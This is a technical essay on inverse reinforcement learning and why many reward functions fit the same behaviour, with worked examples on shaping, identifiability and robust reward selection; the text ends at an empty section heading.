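# How reward ambiguity affects learned policies and inferred preferences in experiments

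## Inferring a reward from behaviour, and why several rewards fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent wants from its behaviour. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. IRL reverses this by searching for the reward function given the behaviour. In their survey of the field, Arora and Doshi (2018) describe its aim as modelling another agent's preferences. Economists have pursued much the same aim since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) find that the two traditions share most of their mathematics and their central difficulty.

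Behaviour seldom has only one explanation. Someone who takes the coast road to work every day may like the view or may dislike the traffic lights on the inland road, and ten more years of the same commute would not show which. Often this doesn't matter. A chauffeur who only has to repeat the drive can take the coast road without knowing the reason. It matters if the traffic lights are removed, or if someone wants to know how much the commuter values the view.

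In 1998, Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring a reward from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave algorithms for it and used the term "degeneracy" for the fact that many rewards fit the same behaviour. As a heuristic, they proposed picking the fitting reward that best separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives. More data does not resolve the ambiguity, because even perfect information about optimal behaviour leaves the reward undetermined, an observation that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace to Russell's original paper.

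### Environments, policies and returns

Work on IRL nearly always describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, dynamics, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function r. The dynamics are the probabilities with which each action in each state leads to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The environment is the MDP without its reward function.

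A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in every state. Following a policy produces a stream of rewards, and the return is their discounted sum, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on the next step counts for 0.9 now, and a reward of 1 on every step from now on adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The value of a state is the return that the agent can expect from there. The action value Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. If the agent acts optimally from then on, the action values satisfy

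Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × the expected value, over next states s′, of max Q\*(s′, a′),

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. An optimal policy takes only actions with the highest Q\* in each state.

A reward may depend on the state alone, on the state and action, or on the next state as well. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that averaging over next states turns the last kind into a reward on states and actions without changing any policy's return. But the average uses one particular set of dynamics, so the two rewards can give the same policy different returns if the dynamics change.

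### Inferring a reward and copying a policy

In the usual IRL problem, the observer knows or can estimate the environment, watches a demonstrator (a person or a program) act in it, and tries to infer the demonstrator's reward. Imitation learning only looks for a policy that behaves as the demonstrator does. Its simplest version, behavioural cloning, uses ordinary supervised learning to fit a rule from states to actions on recorded state-action pairs. It doesn't assume that the demonstrator was good at a task, or even had one.

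IRL can be used for imitation, since an observer can train a policy on the reward it infers. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an algorithm that does this. They proved that the resulting policy performs nearly as well as the demonstrator under the demonstrator's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, such as speed or distance from the kerb. The expected return is then the same weighted sum of the features' expected discounted totals. A policy whose totals match the demonstrator's therefore earns the same expected return, whatever the weights are. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives this derivation and adds that many choices of weights will generally produce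 policies with the same totals. Matching the demonstrator's totals therefore does not ensure that the inferred reward is correct.

People infer a reward partly because it can describe a task more compactly than a table of what to do in every state, but mostly because they hope to use it in situations the demonstrations don't cover. A copied policy carries no information about why the demonstrator took the coast road, so it offers no guidance when the roads change, whereas a correct reward still does. According to Skalse and Abate, inferred preferences don't have to match the demonstrator's own if the purpose is imitation, as long as they help, but they do if the purpose is to understand what an agent wants.

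### Three models of the demonstrator

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires an assumption about how the reward produces the behaviour. This assumption is called the behavioural model, and three such models are standard.

The oldest assumption is that the demonstrator follows an optimal policy for its reward. This is simple, but too strong when the demonstrator is a person, because a single mistake contradicts it.

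Boltzmann rationality allows slips but makes expensive ones rarer. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′)),

with the sum running over all actions a′ in that state. At β = 0 the demonstrator chooses at random, and as β grows the choices approach optimality. What counts is the difference between action values. An action worth 1 more than another is exp(β) times as likely.

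The third model, maximum causal entropy (MCE), makes randomness part of the objective. The demonstrator maximises its return plus a bonus at each step equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities. Entropy measures how spread out these probabilities are, and is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The resulting policy has the same exponential form, with 1/α in place of β and "soft" action values in place of Q\*. The soft values use α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) instead of the maximum over next actions. Skalse and Abate motivate the model with a choice between a direct train and a route that is slightly faster if the traveller misses no connection. A traveller who knows that mistakes are possible may sensibly take the direct train.

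The two noisy models have almost the same formula, but they calculate the value of an action differently. The Boltzmann model's action values assume that the agent will act perfectly from the next step on, while MCE's soft values allow for later randomness. Rawat and Rust describe the Boltzmann model as treating random choice as an error in optimisation. Economists also use the MCE formula to describe an agent that always picks its best action, but whose choices look random because they respond to private circumstances that the observer can't see.

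### The set of rewards that fit

Given an environment, a policy and a behavioural model, the feasible set contains every reward function that would have produced that policy. For an optimal demonstrator, it consists of the rewards under which the demonstrator's expected return equals the best return any policy could get. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, stress that every reward in the set is equally likely to be the true one, and that the set contains infinitely many rewards however many demonstrations the observer collects. They also note that different behavioural models lead to different target rewards from the same policy.

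When the feasible set holds more than one reward, the reward is ambiguous, or in statistical terms not identifiable. Under the optimality model this is always the case, because a reward that is the same everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the demonstrator's. This constant reward still causes problems in current research. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far its return falls short of the best possible. They keep only the rewards that satisfy every limit. Adding demonstrators never enlarges this set, and some provably shrink it. Yet the constant reward remains in the set, and a standard solver may return it depending on how the solver breaks ties, so Kim and colleagues need extra machinery to avoid it.

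### One choice and two rewards

In a small example environment, the agent can take two actions in state S. Action a always leads to state X, and action b always leads to state Y. X and Y each have a single action, which leaves the agent where it is. The discount factor is 0.9.

The true reward is 1 for every step in X and 0 elsewhere, so being in X is worth 10. The agent arrives there one step after leaving S, so taking a is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Taking b is worth 0.

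Suppose a different reward gives 9 immediately for taking action a in S and 0 otherwise. Action a is still worth 9 and action b is still worth 0, so no behavioural model based on action values can distinguish the two rewards here. An optimal demonstrator takes action a under either reward. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 0.1 takes it with probability exp(0.9)/(exp(0.9) + 1), about 71%, under either reward. An MCE demonstrator with α = 10 has the same probability of taking it, because X and Y offer no choice of action and so add no entropy.

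| | True reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for taking a in S | 0 | 9 |
| Paid per step in X | 1 | 0 |
| Worth of a and b in S | 9 and 0 | 9 and 0 |
| Worth of a and b if the dynamics are swapped | 0 and 9 | 9 and 0 |
| Value of being in X rather than Y | 10 | 0 |

The rival reward works perfectly for imitation in this environment. A policy trained on it picks a and collects the full true return of 9. Its regret, which is the best policy's true return minus its own, is therefore zero.

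If the dynamics are swapped so that a leads to Y and b to X, an agent with the true reward would switch to b and still collect 9. A policy trained on the rival reward still picks a, ends up in Y, and earns nothing by the true reward, so its regret is 9. Behavioural cloning would have failed in the same way, so the observer who inferred the rival reward did not get the benefit that was the reason for using IRL.

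The rival reward also misrepresents the agent's preferences. The agent values being in X over being in Y by 10 under the true reward, but the difference is 0 under the rival, so an observer who trusted the rival would report that the agent doesn't care where it ends up.

The following sections report results on imitation, transfer (using a reward or policy under dynamics other than those of the demonstrations) and preference inference. A wrong reward can work perfectly for imitation and still be useless for the other two, so a good imitation score is weak evidence that the reward is correct.

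The rival reward comes from the true reward by potential shaping, which adds the discounted potential of the next state and subtracts that of the current one. Here the potential is 10 at X and 0 elsewhere, and the result is assigned to the action. Similar rivals exist in any environment, so this one isn't a contrived exception. Rawat and Rust construct one by setting the reward for each action to the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes it. Under the MCE model, after scaling by α, this reward fits the behaviour exactly. The soft value of every state is zero, so the future drops out of the calculation and the reward is just the policy written in another form. For the demonstrator with α = 10, this method assigns about −3.4 to a, about −12.4 to b, and zero in X and Y. The gap between a and b is again 9, and X and Y again come out as equally good.

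The whole feasible set is easy to write down. Let p and q be the rewards for a and b in S, and let x and y be the rewards per step in X and Y. Action a is worth p + 9x and action b is worth q + 9y. Seeing an optimal demonstrator take a reveals only that

p + 9x ≥ q + 9y.

This admits the reward that is zero everywhere, and a policy trained on that one might as well take b. So under the optimality model a feasible reward need not even guarantee imitation. A noisy demonstrator is more informative, oddly enough, because the frequency of its mistakes reveals how much they cost. If the observer knows β, or α, the inequality becomes an equation:

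p + 9x − q − 9y = 9.

That is still one equation for four unknowns. (If the observer doesn't know β, the size of the gap is open too, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the Boltzmann policy unchanged.)

Some solutions are harmless. A reward of −1 per step in Y and 0 elsewhere describes an agent that avoids Y, whereas the real agent seeks X, but it still gives the right choice before and after the swap and the right difference of 10 between X and Y. Other solutions are worse than the rival. A reward of 18 for taking action a and −1 for each step in X also satisfies the equation, but it makes X appear worse than Y by 10. The behaviour therefore puts no upper or lower bound on the inferred preference between the two states.

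### Ambiguity and estimation error

In practice, an observer has only a finite set of demonstrations, which adds estimation error, a second source of error that is easy to confuse with ambiguity. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) separates the two by distinguishing the feasible set for the demonstrator's true policy from the feasible set for a policy estimated from data. Ambiguity is the size of the first set, and estimation error is the distance between the two sets.

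In the example, the Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 0.1 chooses action a 71% of the time. From 100 recorded choices, the observer can estimate the gap between the action values with a standard error of roughly 2.2, so an estimate of 7 or 11 would not be surprising. With 10,000 choices the standard error falls to roughly 0.22, and it keeps falling as more choices are recorded. But the extra data only fixes the right-hand side of the equation more precisely at 9. The true reward, the rival and the reward with the sign of the preference reversed all still fit as well as they did before.

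Estimation error is also the more tractable of the two problems. The observer may have to estimate the dynamics as well as the policy, but Lazzati and colleagues report that known algorithms can estimate the feasible set accurately when the states and actions are few and the observer can sample any of them at will. They also report that the number of samples needed grows at most with the square of the number of states. Even when the estimate is accurate, the feasible set is still large.

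Bayesian IRL does not remove this ambiguity, but it does make it explicit. It returns a probability distribution over rewards where other methods return a single reward, and as Gleave and Toyer note, it gives some probability to every reward that is compatible with the demonstrations and that the prior allows. However, rewards that predict the same behaviour receive the same support from the data, so the prior alone determines their relative probabilities. If the prior makes such a rival reward twice as probable as the true one, it will still be twice as probable after a million demonstrations.

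A different kind of data can rule out rewards that more of the same data cannot. Suppose the observer also watches the demonstrator after the swap, when it favours b by 9. This gives a second equation, q + 9x − p − 9y = 9. Adding it to the first gives x − y = 1, and subtracting it gives p = q. These results rule out the rival reward, and the value of being in X rather than Y is 10.

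## What theory says about when ambiguity does harm

In the S, X, Y example, an optimal demonstrator's choice of action a gave the observer a single inequality. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* has the general version, for any environment with finitely many states and a reward that depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate it in matrix form. Let R be the column of rewards, one number per state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

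(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

in every row. P_π is the table of next-state probabilities for an agent that follows π, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. P_a is the same table for an agent that takes action a everywhere, and I is the identity matrix. The factor (I − γP_π)⁻¹ is shorthand for the endless sum I + γP_π + γ²P_π² and so on. Multiplying it by R therefore adds up the discounted rewards that π collects from each state, which gives the value of every state under π. The factor on the left compares where π leads next with where a leads next.

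The condition means that switching to another action once and then returning to π never leads to better states on average. This makes π optimal, because a policy is optimal if no one-step deviation can improve it. In the example, with rewards x and y per step in X and Y, the two states are worth 10x and 10y, so the condition in S is 10x − 10y ≥ 0.

The all-zero reward always passes, because it makes the left-hand side zero for every policy in every environment. Any constant reward c also passes. It gives every state the value c/(1 − γ), and because the rows of both tables sum to 1, the left-hand side is again zero. Amin and Singh point out that an indifferent agent may do anything, including what an agent with preferences would do, so any method guaranteed to recognise indifference would misidentify some agents that have preferences. They therefore count a method as successful if it recovers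 every non-constant reward, whatever it returns for an indifferent agent.

### Different units and different motives

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. The first, representational ambiguity, comes from the choice of scale and zero point for the reward. Multiplying R by a positive number changes no signs in Ng and Russell's condition, and an added constant cancels for the reason just given. The rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) therefore have the same optimal policies whatever the actions, dynamics and discount factor. Amin and Singh rescale every non-constant reward to run from 0 to 1, and prove that two state rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions match.

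The remaining kind, experimental ambiguity, arises when two rewards describe different motives but produce the same behavior in the given environment. Suppose one agent gets a reward of 1 per step in state X and nothing elsewhere, while another also gets 5 per step in state S. Both take action a because neither can stay in S. If they could stay, the second agent would never leave S.

Adding a constant to every reward is harmless only if the task never ends. Suppose a maze ends at the exit and gives a reward of 1 for getting out, with nothing afterwards. If every step gives an extra 1, leaving is worth 2, but wandering forever is worth 10 at γ = 0.9. Gridworlds often end at a goal, so this exception is not rare.

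Even harmless ambiguity restricts what an observer can say about preferences. The statement that an agent values X over Y by 10 depends on the scale, and the statement that it likes X twice as much as Y depends on the constant as well. What survives is a comparison of differences, for instance that the gap between X and Y is three times the gap between Y and S. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit have the same limitation. (A noisy demonstrator with a known β does fix the scale.)

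### Why potential shaping changes no choices

Ng, Harada and Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999, in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Given any function Φ that assigns a number, the potential, to each state, the shaped reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … this adds to the return

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

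Each potential after the first occurs once with a plus and once with a minus, and the two cancel. After n steps the only other term left is γⁿΦ(sₙ), which shrinks to nothing. Every path from s₀ therefore loses exactly Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does on the way. Averaging over paths gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s).

All the action values in a state fall by the same amount, Φ(s), so the differences between them don't change. The optimal actions therefore stay the same, and so do the Boltzmann probabilities, because the factor exp(−βΦ(s)) cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

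MCE needs an extra step because its soft values are not plain averages over paths. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) provides that step. Subtracting Φ(s′) from every soft action value in s′ lowers α log Σ exp(Q(s′, a′)/α) by exactly Φ(s′). After discounting, this offsets the γΦ(s′) that shaping added to the reward. The old soft action values minus Φ(s) therefore solve the soft equation for the new reward, and since that equation has only one solution, they are the new soft action values.

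Adding a constant c to the reward is a case of shaping, with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) in every state. Skalse and colleagues require the potential to be zero in terminal states, where the task ends. The constant does harm in the maze because it violates this requirement.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling may make the resulting policy suboptimal. In IRL the observer usually knows the environment, so the set of feasible rewards can be much larger than shaping and scaling alone would allow.

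The rival reward comes from shaping the true reward with a potential of 10 on X and 0 on S. The move from S to X then earns 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and each step that stays in X earns 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 0. The potential of 10 equals the value of being in X under the true reward, so shaping moves the value of the agent's whole future in X onto the step into X.

### Why a shaped reward fails when the dynamics change

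The proof places no condition on the dynamics, but the rival reward failed when the actions swapped destinations because the observer had recorded it by state and action. The 9 belongs to the transition from S to X, and the rival attaches it to the pair (S, a), which was equivalent only while a led to X. Rawat and Rust make this dependence on the dynamics explicit by averaging Φ(s′) over the training dynamics in their state-action version of a shaped reward.

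If an observer keeps the reward as a function of the next state as well, shaping is harmless under any dynamics with the same discount factor. After the swap, b leads to X and earns the 9, while a leads to Y and earns nothing, so the agent correctly switches to b.

But this only works if the observer already has the right rewards for "a leads to Y" and "b leads to X". Neither transition occurs in training, so the demonstrations don't determine those rewards. A learner that assigns a reward of 9 to "a leads to Y" and 0 to "b leads to X" fits the demonstrations just as well, and after the swap it makes the same mistake as before.

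Ambiguity can also do harm on transitions that occur in training. Skalse and colleagues define next-state redistribution (S′-redistribution) as any change to the reward that leaves the average reward of each state-action pair the same under the training dynamics. Suppose an action reaches X nine times in ten and slips into Y otherwise. A reward of −100 for reaching X and 900 for slipping averages zero, as does a reward of zero for both, so swapping one for the other changes no policy's return in training. If the action slips twice in ten tries after deployment, the first reward averages −80 + 180 = 100, and an agent optimizing it will seek out the action.

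Skalse and colleagues prove that, for every state-action pair whose next-state probabilities differ between training and deployment, redistribution can give the average reward in deployment any value. The two different probability distributions give two independent linear equations in the next-state rewards, so some choice of rewards always satisfies both. They conclude that any data source whose information can be computed from action values is too ambiguous to guarantee transfer, including all three demonstrator models.

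The theorem doesn't limit the size of the rewards, however. If the action slipped 11% of the time instead of 20%, producing the same spurious 100 would take rewards of −1,000 and 9,000. If rewards are bounded and the bound is known, redistribution can do only limited damage when the dynamics change slightly.

Skalse and colleagues note that the result also depends on letting the reward vary with the next state. Otherwise, redistribution disappears, although state-action rewards can still fail, as the rival shows. The example no longer fails under the stricter assumption that the reward depends on the state alone. Taking a and taking b in S must then give the same reward, so the behavior of a demonstrator with a known β correctly reveals that x − y = 1. Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on the subject. Rawat and Rust think it rarely holds in economics, where the costs and benefits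 of an action are usually part of the reward.

### A reward that fits every policy

An earlier example of a reward that fits MCE behaviour perfectly was the logarithm of the policy, scaled by α. If r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) and every state has soft value zero, the soft action values equal the rewards. The soft value of each state is then α log Σ π(a | s) = α log 1 = 0, which matches the assumption, and the resulting policy is exp(log π(a | s)) = π(a | s).

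This argument holds for any policy π that gives every action a nonzero probability, including one chosen by rolling dice. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the demonstrator maximises any reward, let alone a particular one.

If the demonstrator follows the MCE model, the log-policy reward is its true reward shaped by a potential equal to the demonstrator's soft value function. In the example this function is about 12.4 in S, which explains the negative rewards found earlier. More generally, in a gridworld with 25 cells and four actions, a state-action reward has 100 free numbers, while a policy has only 75 because the four probabilities in each cell must sum to 1. The other 25 are the potentials, one for each cell, which the policy does not determine.

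Economists often close this gap by assuming that they know the reward for one "anchor" action in each state. This leaves 75 unknowns for 75 numbers, so the solution is unique. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards while the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. The S, X, Y example shows how easily this can happen. Zero seems a natural anchor for b and for the only actions available in X and Y, but setting those three rewards to zero gives the rival, in which the reward for a is 9.

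Holding back some of the demonstrations for testing doesn't help, since all these rewards predict the held-out behaviour equally well. A close fit can be informative if the model could have fit poorly. For instance, a reward with five features in that gridworld cannot reproduce most policies, so a close fit supports the choice of features. It still doesn't distinguish the true reward from others that use the same features and predict the same behaviour.

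### Comparing what the data leave open with what the use requires

An observer rarely needs to know the exact reward. A data source, such as a Boltzmann demonstrator, may produce the same data for several rewards, and the observer cannot tell those rewards apart. Under a test from Skalse and colleagues, this ambiguity is harmless for a given use, such as computing an optimal policy, if any two rewards that produce the same data also lead to the same output.

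The table gives their results for several sources, assuming unlimited data, a correct behavioural model and a known β. A trajectory is a path of states and actions, and a comparison is a judgement of which of two trajectories is better.

| What the observer sees | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| An optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same optimal actions in every state | Yes |
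| A Boltzmann or MCE policy | Potential shaping and next-state redistribution | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with one common potential for all starting states, and any change on unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Any change on impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of trajectory fragments | Positive scaling, any change on impossible transitions, and in some environments other order-preserving changes | Not always |

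Among the policies, an optimal demonstrator's behavior leaves the reward by far the most ambiguous. Any numbers can serve as the new state values. A reward is then consistent with the behavior if each optimal action exactly achieves its state's value and every other action falls short of it by any amount.

A judge who sometimes makes mistakes reveals more about the reward than one who never does, for the same reason that a noisy demonstrator does. With β = 1, a judge who prefers one trajectory 73% of the time reveals a difference in return of about 1. A judge who never errs reveals only the order, which isn't enough when outcomes are uncertain. If the best of three outcomes is worth 3, the middle one 2 and the worst 0, a sure middle outcome is better than an even gamble between the other two, which is worth 1.5. If the best is worth 10 instead, the order is the same, but the gamble is worth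 5 and is the better choice. This advantage of noisy judgements depends on the noise having exactly the Boltzmann form, as Skalse and colleagues stress.

Noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward of every transition that can occur in training, including the 1 per step in X, so they show that the agent prefers X to Y. But even they don't determine the reward for "a leads to Y" and "b leads to X", which are impossible until the actions swap in the example. A source can therefore be good enough for preference inference but not for transfer.

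Demonstrations can determine some preferences between policies despite the ambiguity. Shaping lowers the return of every policy by the average potential of the starting states, and redistribution doesn't change a policy's return at all. The difference in return between two policies with the same start, in the training environment, is therefore the same for every reward that fits a Boltzmann or MCE demonstrator. In the example, always taking a beats always taking b by 9 under both the true reward and the rival. But demonstrations don't determine the value of being in X rather than Y, because that compares two different starting points, and shaping can change the difference by any amount.

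### How much harm the ambiguity can do

The test by Skalse and colleagues gives only a yes or a no. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that a single unsuitable reward in the feasible set is enough for a no, even if acting on it would cause almost no loss. They define a loss for each use, which depends on the true reward and on what the observer does. For transfer, the loss is the regret under the new dynamics, and for preference inference, it is the distance between the stated and the actual difference in return. Since the true reward could be any member of the feasible set, they measure the harm by the worst loss over that set and recommend the choice that minimizes it.

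Lazzati and Metelli's example has one state, one step and three actions. The feasible set contains two rewards, one that gives 1, 0 and 0 for the three actions and one that gives 1 − Δ, 1 and 0. The best action differs between them, so the yes-or-no test fails. But always taking the first action loses nothing under the first reward and only Δ under the second. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that an even mixture of the first two actions would be better still. For small Δ this is a slip, because the mixture loses 0.5 if the first reward is true. The best mixture takes the second action with probability Δ/(1 + Δ), and its worst-case loss is also Δ/(1 + Δ). For Δ = 0.1 that is about 0.09, slightly less than the 0.1 from always taking the first action.

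Their framework requires limits on the rewards, and the results in the S, X, Y example depend almost entirely on these limits. With a Boltzmann demonstrator and known β, the rewards satisfy p + 9x − q − 9y = 9. If all four rewards lie between 0 and some maximum, the smallest achievable worst-case losses are:

| Use | Maximum reward 1 | Maximum reward 9 | Maximum reward 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting in the same environment | 0 | 0 | 0 |
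| Acting after the swap | 0 | 6.75 | 16.9 |
| Stating the value of X over Y | 0.56 | 10 | 20 |

If no reward can exceed 1, most of the gap of 9 must come from X, because the immediate reward for taking a can explain very little of it. The value of X over Y then lies between 8.9 and 10, and b is always the right choice after the swap. With a maximum of 9, the rival reward becomes feasible, and the value of X over Y could be anything from 0 to 20. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, 10, which can be wrong by 10. An estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could be wrong by 20. After the swap, b could be better than a by as much as 27 or worse by as much as 9, and taking a with probability 1/4 gives the smallest worst-case loss. With a maximum of 18, either X or Y could be the preferred state.

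The claim that behaviour puts no bound on an inferred preference is true only if rewards can be arbitrarily large. Most people would accept some limit on rewards, but demonstrations don't show what it should be, and a limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward.

### Is ambiguity harmless for imitation?

The zero in the first row of the table is the usual reason for ignoring ambiguity in imitation. According to Lazzati and Metelli, many earlier papers neglected the problem because, for their intended use, every reward in the feasible set worked as well as the true one.

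Reward ambiguity does no harm when a learner reproduces the demonstrator's policy, because the learner then earns the demonstrator's return under every possible reward. Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching approach is similar. Lazzati and Metelli interpret it as searching for a policy whose return stays close to the demonstrator's under the worst reward that can be written as a weighted sum of the known features. This guarantee holds only if the true reward is also such a sum. If the demonstrator also cares about something missing from the features, such as noise, a policy can match every feature and still do badly.

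Most IRL methods instead pick one feasible reward and train a policy on it. For these methods, the claim requires several assumptions.

The reward must not make two actions equally good when the demonstrator's real motives favor one of them. Ng and Russell's condition does not ensure this, because the all-zero reward satisfies it and makes every action equally good. In the table by Skalse and colleagues, the optimal demonstrator passes only because it is assumed to use every optimal action. Under that assumption, if the demonstrator never takes b, then b must be strictly worse, which rules out the zero reward. But a real demonstrator may well take the same one of two equally good routes every time out of habit, and an observer relying on the assumption would wrongly infer that the other route is worse. This error would not harm imitation, but it would misstate the demonstrator's preferences.

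Training must also use the demonstrator's dynamics and discount factor. Shaping cancels along a path only if the learner uses the same discount factor γ as the reward. If the learner uses a different factor γ′, a term (γ − γ′)[Φ(s₁) + γ′Φ(s₂) + …] remains. This term depends on the states the agent visits, so it can change which policy is best. Lowering the discount factor to speed up training can therefore make a harmless reward harmful.

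Ambiguity can also do harm because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, reinforcement learning often fails to find the best policy, in which case the order of the others matters too. Suppose three actions are truly worth 10, 9.9 and 0. A reward that values them at 1, 0 and 0.99 has the same best action, so it also fits the behaviour of an optimal demonstrator. But if a learner trained on this reward settles on the second-best action, it chooses the third and loses 10 in true value, instead of the 0.1 it would have lost by choosing the second-best action under the true reward. Boltzmann and MCE demonstrators avoid this problem, since every reward that fits their behaviour gives the same differences in return between policies.

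Finally, an observer usually sees trajectories and not the whole policy. An optimal demonstrator never enters some states, and the only restriction on the reward there is that entering them must not look better than what the demonstrator did. This ambiguity does no harm while a learner stays on the demonstrator's path, but a single wrong action can take it to a state where any action may be optimal under the inferred reward. Boltzmann and MCE demonstrators eventually try every action, so unlimited data would cover every reachable state, but a finite set of demonstrations may not include the rare mistakes that lead off the path.

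## How the simulated experiments are built and scored

The theory assumes unlimited data and a learner that makes no mistakes. Experiments use actual algorithms and often limited data. Most of them are simulations, because only in a simulation does anyone know the true reward. The standard design has five steps:

1. The experimenter fixes an environment and a true reward, and hides the reward from the learner.
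2. A solver computes the demonstrator's policy from the true reward under one of the behavioural models.
3. The learner receives either the whole policy, as a table of action probabilities, or a number of trajectories sampled from it.
4. The learner infers a reward.
5. The experimenter scores this reward, or a policy trained on it, against the true one.

Some rewards are easier to infer than others, so a single run is weak evidence. Experimenters therefore usually repeat the procedure with many random rewards or environments.

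### Why the tasks are small

In a large environment, the policy in the last step has to be trained with reinforcement learning, which can fail even when the reward is right. In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call judging a reward by a policy trained on it the "rollout method", and count such failures as the method's false negatives. In one of their tests, a simulated maze where a point has to get around a wall, policies trained on the true reward had an average true return of −6.59, while policies trained on a reward learned from comparisons had a better average, −5.04. An optimal policy for the true reward would have the highest possible true return, so the difference must come from training.

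A table with at most a few hundred states avoids this problem. Value iteration applies the equation for Q\* repeatedly until the values stop changing, which gives the best policy to any desired accuracy. The same procedure with soft values gives the MCE policy. A bad score then comes from ambiguity, limited data or a wrong behavioural model.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used random decision processes with 18 states and 5 actions, grids with 100 states and windy grids with 400. In a random decision process, a computer draws the next-state probabilities at random, so nobody can tailor the environment to a method. But it lacks the corridors and dead ends of real tasks, where one wrong turn can set the agent back a long way. Mazes have these features, and moving a wall changes the dynamics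 without moving the goal, which makes mazes a natural test of transfer.

In a windy grid, the wind pushes the agent one extra cell, and the agent can't affect the wind. Rolland and colleagues prove that a variable the agent can't affect leaves the reward ambiguous no matter how many demonstrators the learner observes. For example, an extra reward of 5 whenever the wind blows north raises every policy's return by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best, and demonstrations can't reveal it. Experimenters can therefore use windy grids to test whether a score counts this harmless ambiguity as an error.

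### How a method picks one reward

In the fourth step, the method must return either one of the many rewards in the feasible set or an average of them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort methods into three groups. Some pick an arbitrary feasible reward, some guard against the worst feasible reward, and some average over the set.

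Ng and Russell's linear program belongs to the first group. It finds the reward that maximizes the total gap in value between the demonstrated action and the next-best one, minus a penalty of λ times the sum of the absolute rewards. The penalty favours sparse rewards, which are zero in most states. In the S, X, Y example, with one reward per state between −1 and 1, the gap is 10x − 10y. For any λ between 0 and 10, the solution is therefore 1 in X, −1 in Y and 0 in S. This solution implies that the agent dislikes Y as strongly as it likes X, but the real agent doesn't dislike Y. For λ above 10, the solution is 0 in every state.

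Maximum entropy methods choose the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable under the MCE model. All feasible rewards make them equally probable, so the result depends on where the search starts and on any penalty. In the example with α = 10 and unlimited data, gradient ascent from all-zero rewards ends at about 0.05 for taking a, −0.05 for taking b, 0.49 per step in X and −0.49 per step in Y. This puts the value of X over Y at 9.9, close to the true 10, and leads to the right choice after the swap. A search that started from the rival reward would stay there, because that reward already fits perfectly.

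Bayesian methods need a prior, and a common choice is uniform over a box in which every reward lies between −1 and 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this prior can make some policies more likely than others before any data arrive. They construct priors that weight all policies equally and compute the average feasible reward exactly. Under the MCE model, this average is the log-policy reward, up to scale, which leads to the wrong action after the swap. A prior with no bias between policies can therefore still lead to bad transfer. In their test, on 10-by-10 grids where the arrow actions reverse direction in the second grid, policies trained on such averages mostly repeated the demonstrator's actions.

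An experiment on IRL always tests the ambiguity together with a selection rule, which picks one reward from those that fit the data. A good transfer score may only mean that the rule favours rewards like the true one. For example, gridworlds often have a single rewarding goal, and a sparsity penalty favours rewards of that kind. Running several rules on the same data helps separate the effect of the rule from the effect of the ambiguity. Computing the best and worst scores over the whole feasible set is better where possible.

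### Scores based on policies and preferences

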